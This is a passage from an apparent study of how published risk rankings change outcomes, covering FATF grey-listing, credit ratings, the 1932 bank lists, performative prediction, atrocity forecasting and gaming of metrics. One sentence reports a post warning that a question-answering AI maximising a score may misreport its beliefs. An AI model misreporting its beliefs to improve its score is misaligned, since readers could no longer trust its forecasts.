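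The timing fits Morse's account, but some listed countries also faced other pressure. The FATF threatened to suspend Turkey's membership, so we cannot tell from Turkey's reforms what listing alone would have achieved. A law against financing terrorism may also do little if nobody enforces it. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results concern the pressure on countries to comply, and do not show whether listing reduces money laundering.

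Fear of losing money could also produce new laws even if the losses never came. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes how businesses and civil society groups have used the threat of economic harm to push governments into compliance, and how governments have used it to weaken opposition to new laws. All of them have a reason to make the threat sound serious, so their warnings are poor evidence of how much greylisting costs.

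### The IMF estimate

The best-known estimate comes from an International Monetary Fund paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). After excluding countries with missing data, the paper covers 81 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, 28 of which had been on the grey list.

Many things drive foreign investment, from American interest rates to a country's credit rating, and some of them may also predict listing. Counting changes over time and interactions, Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. They used lasso, a method that drops the least useful variables by means of a penalty like the one in the Early Warning Project's model. They ran it once to find the variables that best predict capital inflows, and again to find those that best predict listing. They then put every variable that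 either search had selected into an ordinary regression:

capital inflow = a × listed + selected controls + country effect + year effect + error

Here "listed" equals 1 in the quarter of the listing and the three quarters on either side, and 0 otherwise. The second search is needed because the first might leave out a variable that only weakly predicts inflows, which would distort a if that variable strongly predicts listing.

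The estimate of a was −7.6, meaning inflows were lower by 7.6% of the quarter's GDP (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%). Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% to 3.6% of GDP. If the loss lasted all seven quarters, it would total about 13% of a year's GDP. Kida and Paetzold concede that the effect seems large, though about a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a bigger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

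This estimate does not isolate stigma, because its seven quarters begin before the FATF publishes anything and so include investors' reactions to a bad evaluation and to other problems in the country. With only one quarter on either side of the listing, the estimate fell to 4.8%.

### What happens on the day of publication

Lagarda and Verastegui of the Inter-American Development Bank came closer to the stigma test. They compared each listed country with itself, using up to four quarters on each side of publication. They fitted one trend line to the quarters before the listing and another to the quarters from the listing onwards, and measured the gap between the two lines at the listing date. A country's laws don't suddenly get worse when the FATF publishes its list, so weak laws alone should not produce a gap.

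In one study, capital inflows fell by 1.43% of quarterly GDP after a country joined the FATF list, and inflows through banks fell by 1.25%. These measures overlap, so they should not be added together. The drop almost disappeared in a test that used other FATF publication dates as the listing dates, so a seasonal pattern or other news that regularly came out at the same time is an unlikely explanation.

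Stigma probably explains most of this drop, but not necessarily all of it. Banks also learn from the listing that the country failed to improve in the time it had, which is new information if they expected it to succeed. And quarterly data are too coarse to separate the listing's effect from that of a political crisis that began a few weeks earlier. But some banks see a listing coming and leave in advance, so the drop at publication could understate the label's full effect.

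When countries left the list, inflows made up only 40% to 70% of the earlier drop. By then the FATF had certified that their controls were better than before, yet the countries were still attracting less money. Lagarda and Verastegui think this is because banks cannot quickly rebuild relationships they have cut. The estimate covers only the period around delisting, so the rest of the money may return later.

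### Why other studies find little effect

Several earlier studies found small effects or none. Kida and Paetzold summarise one by Robert Kudrle, who looked at 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 and found little systematic change in their share of offshore banking. Another study, of 126 countries, found no consistent effect on the growth of foreign bank claims. A third, by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, used monthly records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. After a country was listed, it received 7% to 10% fewer payments from the rest of the world, but the number it sent did not change consistently.

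Some of the disagreement comes from the data. The 126-country study used annual figures, which can hide a sharp fall that lasts only a few months. Studies of different kinds of money can also reach different results without any of them being wrong, since a bank can refuse a new loan to a listed country more easily than it can recall an old one. Tax havens may also not respond like the emerging economies that Kida and Paetzold studied.

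The estimated effect of listing can depend heavily on which countries are included. Morse's 2019 study found that listing reduced lending by foreign banks by about 15%, but gaps in the data limited the analysis to ten listed countries. When two other political scientists reran it with all 47 listed countries, the estimated fall was only 2% or 3%, which could easily be chance. Specialists who help banks screen customers also told them that banks consult dozens or even hundreds of lists and hold detailed data on individual clients. The FATF's opinion of a whole country may add little to that.

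Their result does not show that listing is harmless, though. With a newer statistical method and more years of data, they estimated a fall of about 9%, with a margin of error from a 35% fall to a 26% rise. That range easily includes Morse's 15%.

An average close to zero could also hide opposite reactions. The economist Donato Masciandaro and colleagues describe a "stigma paradox" in *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres, Capital Flows and Blacklisting*. Some customers want secrecy, so an official warning that a country's controls are weak attracts them. The country then gains business from the warning and has less reason to reform. This is most plausible for small offshore centres that depend on such customers. A country that needs ordinary trade finance has much less to gain from a reputation for secrecy.

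Evidence for the paradox is thin. Kudrle found that some havens' business grew after they were listed, but it might have grown anyway. Among the 126 countries in the other study, money flowing out rose significantly, but money flowing in did not, although the paradox predicts that it would.

These studies suggest that inflows are likely to fall after grey-listing, especially in emerging economies, but the size of the fall is much less certain. The estimated drop of 1% to 1.5% of quarterly GDP at publication is a better guide to stigma than the IMF's 7.6%, because it excludes more of the effects of earlier problems.

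### When Moody's changed the grades but not its opinion

A change in how Moody's rated American public bonds provides a cleaner test. The credit rating agency had long graded the bonds of US states, cities and other public bodies on a separate scale from those of companies and foreign governments. In spring 2010 it moved them to its global scale. Moody's (2010) set out how many steps each grade would move, in guidance covering nearly 18,000 combinations of issuer and security. Some bonds rose by up to three steps, while those of hospitals and housing agencies did not move.

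The Boston Municipal Research Bureau's *Boston's Bonds Now Rated Aaa by Moody's* (2010) explains that Boston's bonds received the top grade, Aaa, although Moody's had not changed its view of the city's finances. Anyone who had read the guidance on the new grade knew it did not mean Boston had become safer.

Investors still responded to the upgrades. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018), in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, compared upgraded bonds with bonds whose ratings had not changed, and concluded that ratings matter to investors and issuers even apart from rules that require investors to use them. The upgraded issuers could borrow more cheaply, and the effect was permanent, according to a summary by the CFA Institute (2019). The reaction was stronger where small investors held more of the bonds, perhaps because these investors were less likely to have read the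 guidance.

*Can Credit Rating Agencies Affect Election Outcomes?*, by Cunha, Ferreira and Silva, found that sitting politicians in upgraded municipalities won larger vote shares and were more likely to be re-elected. Some voters thought better of these politicians because of the upgrade. Others owned local bonds and had become richer, so the label alone does not explain the result.

The recalibration mostly passes the stigma test, with two reservations. First, the new grades did inform investors who had not known how the old scale compared with the global one, even though the cities themselves had not changed. Second, every change was an upgrade. If a better grade gets a city cheaper loans than its finances alone would, a worse grade probably makes its loans more expensive, but the study cannot show whether the two effects are equal.

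### Who bears the cost

The FATF lists a country because of what its government has failed to do, but many of the people harmed by the listing have no say over the country's laws. Lagarda and Verastegui could not separate lawful money from criminal money in their data. They reason that ordinary bank transfers and investments mostly serve legitimate business, so a large fall in the total must affect some legitimate business. A small exporter may lose the credit it needs to ship its goods because a foreign bank no longer wants to deal with any bank in the country.

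Listing a country can also raise costs for its migrants. Morse reported that sending money home to the Philippines became much more expensive while the country was on the list. Filipino nurses in Dubai may have to pay higher fees even though they cannot change Philippine banking laws. Charities with staff in Yemen depend on the same kinds of bank transfer and could face the same delays, although none of these studies measured the effect on charities. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite research that links grey-listing to lower development aid. But the two political scientists who reran Morse's analysis found a fall in World Bank aid only when they used one particular method of filling gaps in the data.

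Listing a country puts pressure on its government partly by harming bystanders. Remittance companies in the Philippines lobbied for new laws because their business was suffering. If listing hurt only the ministers responsible, fewer people would have a reason to demand reform. That does not make the harm fair, but a rater that prevented all of it might also remove much of the incentive to change.

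Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) found that a country's compliance with anti-money-laundering standards depends mainly on its wealth and size, probably because compliance has high fixed costs. Specialist investigators and software are a much heavier burden for a small, poor state than for France. Poor countries also seem to lose more when the FATF lists them. In Lagarda and Verastegui's study, inflows through banks dropped by 1.45% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 0.56% in advanced ones.

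Some of the lost money may only have moved into cash, informal transfer networks or cryptocurrency. Kida and Paetzold looked for this in the unexplained gaps in countries' international accounts. The gaps grew slightly around listing, but far too little to account for the fall in inflows. Even a small shift works against the FATF's purpose, since informal payments are harder to monitor.

### The Failed States Index

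The best-known dispute over a label in this field concerned the word "failed" in the Failed States Index, which the Fund for Peace, a non-governmental organisation in Washington, began to publish with the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 2005. The index scored countries on twelve indicators of social, economic and political pressure. Critics objected that "failed" sounded like a final verdict and that the index applied it to countries with very little in common. The economist William Easterly and the researcher Laura Freschi argued in 2010 that "state failure" had no coherent definition and had led to confused policy.

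In 2014 the Fund for Peace renamed its Failed States Index the Fragile States Index. It explained that the old name had become a distraction from the index's purpose, which was to encourage discussion of how to make people safer and improve their lives. It kept the twelve indicators, so the new name addressed the complaint about tone but largely left unanswered the complaint that the index lumped different countries together.

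Neither objection depends on proof that a country lost an investor or a loan. A rater may have good reason to drop an insulting or misleading label even if it cost no one money. But a claim that the word "failed" drove away investment would need the kind of evidence that exists for the grey list. The renaming is a poor test of that claim. The label changed and the method did not, but every country got the new name at once, so no group kept the old one for comparison.

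### Would an atrocity forecast have the same effect?

None of these studies measured aid or investment lost through an atrocity-risk ranking, and the grey-list results are a poor guide to such losses. Regulators fine banks that neglect money laundering, which gives them a strong reason to watch the FATF's lists. A bank that lends to a country near the top of the Early Warning Project's ranking faces no such penalty. A high rank might even bring a country some money, since the United States considers the ranking when it chooses countries for its stabilisation programmes.

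Researchers could use the project's own revisions to find out. For example, they could check whether investors or donors treated South Sudan differently after a revision to the model made it jump to 18th place, compared with countries with similar problems whose ranks didn't change. One country would prove little, especially one whose troubles were already well known. But if a revision moved several countries at once, researchers could compare them as a group with countries whose ranks stayed the same.

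## Rankings that change the outcome they predict

If a ranking causes money to leave a listed country, and losing that money makes the predicted disaster more likely, the ranking is self-fulfilling as well as stigmatising. One simple model covers both this case and the self-defeating one, in which a warning leads people to prevent the disaster.

### How a published risk can change the real risk

Let r be the risk that a rater publishes for an actor, and b the risk that the actor would face if the rater published nothing. The actor's resulting risk, q, is then

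q = b + s·r

Here s measures how much people's reactions to the forecast change the real risk. If s is 0.6, each published percentage point adds 0.6 points to the real risk. The ranking is self-fulfilling when s is positive and self-defeating when s is negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has a 2% chance of failing this year and that its depositors are nervous, so s = 0.6. If a rater publishes 2%, a few depositors withdraw their money and the risk rises to 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2%. If the rater publishes 3.2% instead, the risk rises to 3.92%, so that forecast is too low as well. The rater can be right only by publishing 5%, because 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5. A forecast that equals the risk it produces is self-consistent. Setting q equal to r gives the general formula:

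r = b / (1 − s)

If a rater published a 5% risk of failure for hundreds of such banks, about one in twenty would fail, and the rater would have an excellent record. That record would not show that only one in fifty would have failed if the rater had published no ratings.

Suppose that a country has a 10% risk of mass killing and that foreign governments send mediators when they read an alarming number, so s = −0.5. Publishing 10% cuts the risk to 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5%. The self-consistent forecast is 10 / 1.5, or about 6.7%, and publishing it leaves the risk at that level. The country is therefore safer if the rater publishes the inaccurate forecast of 10%. A rater that cared only about saving lives could go further and publish 20%, which cuts the risk to zero in the model. In reality, governments would soon notice that the killings it predicted weren't happening, and they would stop reacting.

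Among other simplifications, the model treats publishing nothing the same as publishing a risk of zero, although a zero might reassure people. It also has readers react the same way at every level of risk, but real readers may ignore a 3% risk and panic at 30%.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

Economists debated this problem long before anyone ranked countries by their risk of atrocities. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that an authoritative forecast would change what people did, and so change the economy. If the forecaster published a corrected number to allow for this, people would react to that number too, and the forecaster would have to correct it again, apparently without end.

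In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can in principle be correct even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the trailing one.

Their argument can be shown on a square graph with the published risk along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side, both from 0 to 100%. The two are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A curve from the left edge to the right edge shows how the resulting risk depends on the published one. Unless the curve jumps, it has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast published at that point comes true.

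With risk rankings, a small change in the published risk may well cause a large change in the actual risk. Suppose that foreign governments send mediators only to countries with a published risk of 5% or more, and that a country has a risk of 8% without mediators and 3% with them. Any forecast below 5% leaves the risk at 8%, and any forecast of 5% or more reduces it to 3%, so whatever the rater publishes will be wrong. Any ranking with an official "high-risk" group could have this problem if readers act on the label and ignore the number.

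There can also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose depositors keep their money in a bank while its published risk of failure is below 20%, but all withdraw it if the published risk is higher. Then forecasts of 2% and 100% may both be correct, and the rater's choice between them determines whether the bank survives.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains such differences by how people respond to one another. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If a group has many hermits, it tends towards a stable outcome, and anyone who can forecast that outcome privately can also forecast it publicly. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecast can come true simply because people believe it, so the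 forecaster's main difficulty is being believed.

Even if a correct forecast exists, a rater may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster in the 1954 argument has to know the whole reaction in advance, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a philosophical critique of Simon, objects that his proof depends less on mathematics than on assumptions about society. The objection seems fair, because the theorem shows that some forecast would be correct if reactions are smooth, but whether they are smooth depends on how people such as depositors and diplomats behave.

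Trial and error will not always lead to the right number either. Suppose b is 10% and the reaction is very strong, with s = −1.5. The self-consistent forecast is 10 / 2.5 = 4%. A rater that first publishes 10% will see the risk drop to zero, publish zero the next year, see the risk return to 10%, and keep alternating. The philosopher Roger Buck had read the theorem as a claim about such a series of corrections, in which the forecaster eventually catches up with the public. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that Buck had misunderstood it.

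### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in a 2020 paper also called *Performative Prediction*. In it, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, applies the term both to self-fulfilling predictions and to those that make themselves inaccurate.

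Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They proved that if the bank keeps retraining its model on the latest data, the model eventually settles, provided that a small change in it has only a limited effect on people's behaviour and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In the simple model above, this means that s must lie between −1 and 1. Each correction then multiplies the distance from the self-consistent forecast by the size of s. The rater of the nervous bank starts three points too low, and is 1.8 points too low after one correction and 1.08 after two.

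A model that has settled in this way fits all the new data, but its predictions helped produce them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. A rater that retrained its model every year could end up treating the effects of its own ranking as facts about the countries. The Early Warning Project largely avoids this because its model learned almost entirely from years before its list was public, so its estimates are closer to b than to q. They reflect the effects of whatever prevention was normal in those years, but not of the project's own warnings.

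A self-consistent forecast doesn't always get the best accuracy score. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin would land heads 60% of the time without a forecast, and each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the real chance. The self-consistent forecast is 62.5%. But the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 66.7%, even though the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. The exaggerated forecast moves the coin further from fifty-fifty, which makes it easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the error in the forecast.

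*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, studies scoring rules when forecasts can change the outcome they predict. These rules reward experts for reporting their true beliefs as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a related post about AI systems that answer questions, warns that a system maximising such a score may misreport its beliefs even when a self-consistent forecast exists.

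When disasters are rare, the temptation to misreport may do some good. A rater minimizing expected squared error would publish 0% instead of 5% for the nervous bank, and the bank's risk would stay at 2%. In the example with mediators, it would publish 17.5%, which would reduce the country's risk to 1.25%. In both cases the rater makes the event more predictable by making it less likely, but it has to mislead its readers to do so. If a disaster were already more likely than not, a rater could improve its accuracy by making the disaster certain.

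### The American bank lists of 1932

During the Great Depression, an American official accidentally created a good test of a self-fulfilling list. President Hoover had set up the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) after a wave of bank closures, and in February 1932 it began lending to banks in secret, even using codes in its messages to them. The Federal Reserve's discount window, its standing facility for emergency loans, charged 1.5 to 2 percentage points less interest, but only 39% of banks were eligible to use it at the end of 1931. By June 1933, 44% of American banks had received RFC loans.

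On 22 August 1932, the clerk of the House of Representatives began on his own initiative to publish partial lists of the borrowers. The lists contained no grades or forecasts. But a bank that had needed a secret loan looked weak, so depositors could read the lists as a blacklist.

In *Managing stigma during a financial crisis* (2018), the economist Sriya Anbil found that depositors withdrew more money from the banks on the lists than from other banks. An earlier version of the study (2017) adds that the stigma faded for the first banks named once later lists had named others.

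In *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*, Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017) studied what happened inside banks in the Federal Reserve's Sixth District, in the American South, from January 1931 to September 1933. They compared several groups of banks with those that had borrowed only from the discount window, whose loans stayed secret.

| Group of banks | Bonds and securities | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Named on a list | 9.8 points lower | 15.3 points lower |
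| Continued to borrow from the RFC | 5.2 points lower | 5.5 points lower |
| Switched from the RFC to the discount window | 4.1 points lower | Similar |

Anbil and Vossmeyer think withdrawals probably explain the larger falls at the named banks, which had to lend less and sell assets to pay their depositors. A bank forced to sell bonds during a depression will often get a poor price, which brings it closer to the failure its depositors feared.

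The named banks may have been weaker from the start, which would explain some of the difference. They were also 52% more likely to borrow from the RFC after the list came out, even though everyone expected further lists. They may have been desperate, or they may have had little left to hide because their names were already public. The comparison with other banks that continued to borrow from the RFC is fairer, and there the gap in loans is still almost ten points. These results make it likely that the lists weakened the banks they named, but they cover deposits and loans rather than failures, so we can't tell from them how many of those banks failed as a result.

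A later episode suggests more clearly that depositors responded to more than the banks' finances. In 1933 the US government temporarily closed all banks, then let them reopen on different dates. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023) found in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* that deposits grew faster at the banks that reopened first than at comparable or even stronger banks that reopened a few days or weeks later. The later banks' disadvantage lasted a decade, but it had no measurable effect on how quickly local economies recovered, because the money moved to other banks. Even lasting harm to a named actor may therefore harm society as a whole very little.

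How strongly depositors react also depends on how much they could lose. Anderson and Copeland (2019), in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*, found that New York banks with unpublished balance sheets lost fewer deposits in 1933 than banks that had to publish theirs, but that the difference disappeared in 1934, after the federal government began insuring deposits.

### Credit ratings of governments

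A government's credit rating could be self-fulfilling, like the bank's judgement of a loan applicant. After a downgrade, lenders demand more interest, which makes the government's debt harder to pay and default more likely.

Moody's upgrades of American cities in 2010 are good evidence that a grade can affect interest rates by itself, though a national government may have other ways to reassure its lenders.

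The step from higher borrowing costs to default is less certain, because higher interest rates take time to strain a government's budget. Suppose a government owes as much as its country produces in a year and must replace a seventh of its loans each year. If a downgrade adds two percentage points to the interest on new loans, the extra cost is only about 0.3% of national income in the first year, rising to 2% a year once all the loans have been replaced. A government can often find that much through taxes or spending cuts. But if the downgrade frightens lenders into refusing to replace the old loans at any interest rate, it works like a bank run, and the government must suddenly find a seventh of national income.

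A default that follows a downgrade is, by itself, weak evidence that the downgrade caused it, since agencies downgrade governments whose finances are getting worse. A convincing test would need a downgrade that was made in error or because the agency changed its method.

### How a harmful prediction can look accurate

Research on medical predictions suggests that a rater might not notice the harm done by a self-fulfilling ranking in its accuracy statistics. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with terminal cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients with the best chance of surviving another six months. It builds a model that correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will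 die sooner, and it stops treating those patients. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating the wrong patients.

Withdrawing treatment can make the model look more accurate. In an invented example, suppose that 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. The Early Warning Project's test of random pairs would here compare one survivor with one patient who died. If ties count as half, the model scores 60% while everyone receives treatment. After the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more of them die, and the score rises to 71% because the patients with the worse prospects now do even worse.

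Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal the problem in this example, because the model predicted that 40% of the fast-growing group would survive and only 20% did. But if the hospital then retrained the model on the new data, the model would correctly predict 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their simplified setting, a model whose percentages are correct both before and after doctors start using it has not helped patients. Its use either changed no treatments or changed them only where treatment makes no difference.

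Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations. There is also some evidence from real patients, in a field where people have long suspected that predictions change outcomes. Many people who survive a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors often withdraw life support if they expect no recovery. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that the patient then dies, so nobody finds out whether the doctors were mistaken.

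Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review 1,431 patients who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive, but all the experts who reviewed the case agreed in only 15.9%. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in 14.2% of cases, and all of them did in 18 cases. Most of these patients probably had little hope, but a minority may have died because of a forecast. These estimates are opinions, and the experts knew the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

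An aid agency may reasonably prefer to spend its money where projects are likely to succeed, and use a risk ranking to choose those places. If the agency leaves the countries ranked most dangerous, and if aid would have done the most good there, those countries will get worse and the ranking will appear more accurate than before.

### Could an atrocity forecast cause killing?

Publishing a forecast of mass killing could make it come true, and the withdrawal of aid is only one way this could happen. Aid workers bring food and wages but also act as witnesses, so killing may be easier to hide after they leave.

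A ranking can also make the violence it predicts more likely by frightening people. If members of a minority read that they are in danger, they may buy weapons to protect themselves. The government may take this as preparation for a revolt and attack first. This can happen even if neither side wants a massacre. But a ranking of countries gives only a percentage for each country and doesn't identify the likely victims, who usually know more about the threat than a foreign statistician does.

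A forecast might also encourage rebels. A group too weak to win alone may attack in the hope that the government will retaliate against civilians and that foreign armies will then intervene. If rebels thought a high rank made intervention more likely, they would have more reason to attack. However, the warnings about the Rohingya achieved little, which gives rebels reason to doubt that a high rank would bring help.

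The people who supply the data may be in danger too. The United Nations often relies on local informants in war zones, and *Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention* (Albrecht 2023) warns that combatants may attack people they suspect of helping the UN. Combatants would have a stronger motive if they knew the information went into forecasts used to decide where peacekeepers go. This danger is smaller for the Early Warning Project, which uses public statistics.

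In 2013 the political scientist Idean Salehyan argued that forecasting a war can make it more likely. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that North Korea will attack the South within a year. South Korea, Japan and the United States put their warships on alert as a precaution. North Korea and China see this as a provocation and respond in kind, making war more likely than it was before the forecast. Nobody here has misread the forecast or acted recklessly, so better communication would not have helped.

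Salehyan expected forecasters to reply that their methods are at least better than educated guesses, and found this convincing. Salehyan was less convinced by a second expected reply, that politicians have to decide what to do with the results. Salehyan's reason was that politicians give statistical forecasts extra weight because the forecasts look scientific, so scholars share responsibility for how others use them.

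Salehyan gave too little weight to the comparison with guesswork. Admirals also put ships on alert because of rumours and hunches. A public forecast makes matters worse only if it is more alarming than what admirals would otherwise have believed, or if they trust it more. A forecast less alarming than the rumours could calm people down.

Salehyan described a danger but gave no case in which a forecast had started a war. Albrecht's warning about informants is also about what combatants might do. A published atrocity forecast could plausibly cause killing, but this is still a conjecture.

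Even a weak reaction would matter. The average estimate on the Early Warning Project's 2024–25 list was 1.6%, which implies between two and three new mass killings across about 170 countries in two years. If s were 0.1, publication would add about 0.27 to that number, or about one extra mass killing every seven years, and if s were −0.1, it would prevent as many. Nobody could detect either effect in the few years since the list became public.

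### When prevention makes a good forecast look wrong

When a warning leads to prevention, the forecast behind it can look exaggerated even if it was accurate. Suppose a rater correctly gives each of 20 countries a 10% risk of a mass killing. If nobody reacts, about two of the countries should have one. If the warnings lead to prevention that halves the risk, the expected number drops to one. A critic can then say that the rater exaggerated the danger by a factor of two, although the warnings prevented one mass killing on average.

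If 20 countries each have a correctly estimated 10% risk of a mass killing, 18 of them can be expected not to have one. Counting 19 false alarms out of 20, as some critics would, is therefore unfair even if no killings were prevented.

Chance makes the record even harder to interpret. If the 10% estimates were right and nobody prevented anything, there would still be a 39% chance of no more than one mass killing among the 20 countries. If prevention had halved the risk, there would still be a 26% chance of two or more, and the warnings would seem to have achieved nothing. A rater would need about 180 such forecasts to distinguish a true rate of 10% from one of 5% with reasonable confidence. Only four countries had estimates above 10% in 2024–25. At four countries every two years, collecting 180 forecasts would take 90 years.

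Raters can also use this problem to excuse any false alarm, by saying that the warning may have prevented the event. How believable this excuse is depends on how often warnings lead to action. In an essay in the collection by Zapata and colleagues, Clionadh Raleigh questions the assumption that more accurate and timely warnings will prevent conflict. If Raleigh is right, most false alarms are wrong predictions.

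### How accurate published atrocity forecasts have been

The Early Warning Project tested its model mostly on past events. In *Genocide Forecasting*, Goldsmith and Butcher ran a rarer kind of test, checking forecasts that had been public for years. They examined the Atrocity Forecasting Project's list of the 15 countries most likely to see a genocide or politicide begin between 2011 and 2015. The model behind the list used 19 variables, including slow-changing ones, such as infant mortality, and fast-changing ones, such as elections and conflicts in neighbouring states.

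Experts disagree about which events count as genocide, so Goldsmith and Butcher used several measures. According to Genocide Watch, killing on that scale began in nine countries during the period, and four of them were on the list. Fifteen countries picked at random from the 142 in the model would have included about one of the nine. The list included half of the cases recorded by the Political Instability Task Force, a research group whose data the forecasters had used to build their model. It also included a third of the countries about which United Nations advisers issued warnings, but this mainly shows how far the forecasters agreed with the UN, since a warning doesn't mean that killings took place.

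About 90% of the countries without an event were correctly absent from the list, but a forecaster who never warned about any country would score 100% on this measure. Because genocide is rare, the share of listed countries that had no event is more revealing. On Genocide Watch's count, it was 11 of 15.

Still, the list contained useful surprises. The Central African Republic ranked first, based on data that ended in 2010. The International Crisis Group, which monitors conflicts worldwide, began to express serious concern about the country only after a coup in 2013.

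These results come from the forecasters themselves, and the project published its list in August 2012, when almost a third of the period had already passed. The late date also makes prevention a weak explanation for the 11 false alarms. To prevent most of the predicted events, governments would have had to act on the list quickly in many countries at once, and someone would probably have noticed.

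### How raters could tell error from prevention

Salehyan concluded that we can never know whether a forecast was accurate if people's knowledge of it changed the future. That is true for a single country, but a rater could learn something about the accuracy of many forecasts if it records more than which disasters occurred.

The simplest step is to record what people did after each warning. If false alarms are mostly errors, they should be about as common in countries that received help as in similar countries that didn't. If prevention works, they should be more common in the countries that received help. This comparison will tend to understate the effect of prevention, because mediators usually go where the danger is greatest.

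A rater could also compare its record before and after it began publishing its estimates. Suppose that countries with an estimate of 10% had a mass killing 10% of the time while the estimates were private, and 5% of the time once they were public. Prevention could explain the drop, but so could a more peaceful world, so the rater should check whether the rate fell as much in countries whose warnings received little attention.

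*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the forecast as one of the causes of the outcome, along with the facts it is based on. A country with alarming facts normally gets an alarming forecast, so nobody can tell which one led to the outcome. To separate their effects, a rater needs countries with similar facts but different forecasts. Revisions to the model, like the one that moved South Sudan, can provide these.

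The rater could also publish two estimates for each country, one if outsiders do no more than usual and one if they take a specific step, such as sending mediators. Readers would then know in advance that the forecast included a lower risk after mediation. The rater could test only one of the two estimates in each country, but could check both kinds across many countries.

A better method comes from medicine, where van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a prediction model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients with those of caregivers who don't have it. Such a trial measures whether the predictions help people, which accuracy statistics cannot. A rater could similarly send detailed briefings about its forecasts to a random half of the embassies and aid offices in listed countries. Mass killings are too rare to serve as the outcome, but the rater could track visits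 by mediators, spending on prevention and smaller outbreaks of violence, and would have some results within a few years.

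## Gaming: better scores without less risk

Better scores are good evidence of reform only if actors could not have got them more easily by gaming, which leaves the risk unchanged. Raters nonetheless often judge a ranking by whether the scores improve.

Suppose a rater grades chemical plants on the share of workers who have passed a safety course. A plant that trains its workers thoroughly has really improved. A plant that trains them only in the evacuation drill the rater will watch is teaching to the test, but this still saves lives if workers need that drill in a gas leak. A plant that replaces the course with a ten-minute video nobody can fail is gaming, because its score rises while its workers learn nothing. A plant that forges the certificates commits fraud. The rater can punish the forger for lying, but the plant that uses the video has told the truth and broken no rule.

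### Goodhart's law and reactivity

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them to control the economy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the popular version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before anyone rewards a high pass rate, the plants that have one are mostly those that train well. Once a grade depends on the pass rate, plants look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not involve training.

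A measure can lose some of its value when it becomes a target and still be useful, so the popular version of Goodhart's law, which says that it stops being a good measure, is too strong. How much value it loses depends on how much easier gaming is than real improvement.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder use the term reactivity for people's tendency to change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. The term covers both reform and gaming. In 2007 they described how American law schools responded to a magazine's rankings. Some schools hired their own graduates for short periods to raise their employment rate. Others moved applicants with weak test scores into part-time programmes, whose students the magazine did not count.

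### Cars strengthened on one side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crash-tests new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it added a test that imitates a car hitting a tree or pole with its front corner. A quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, so the impact largely misses the structure that normally absorbs it. At first, about 10% of cars earned a good rating and 40% a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

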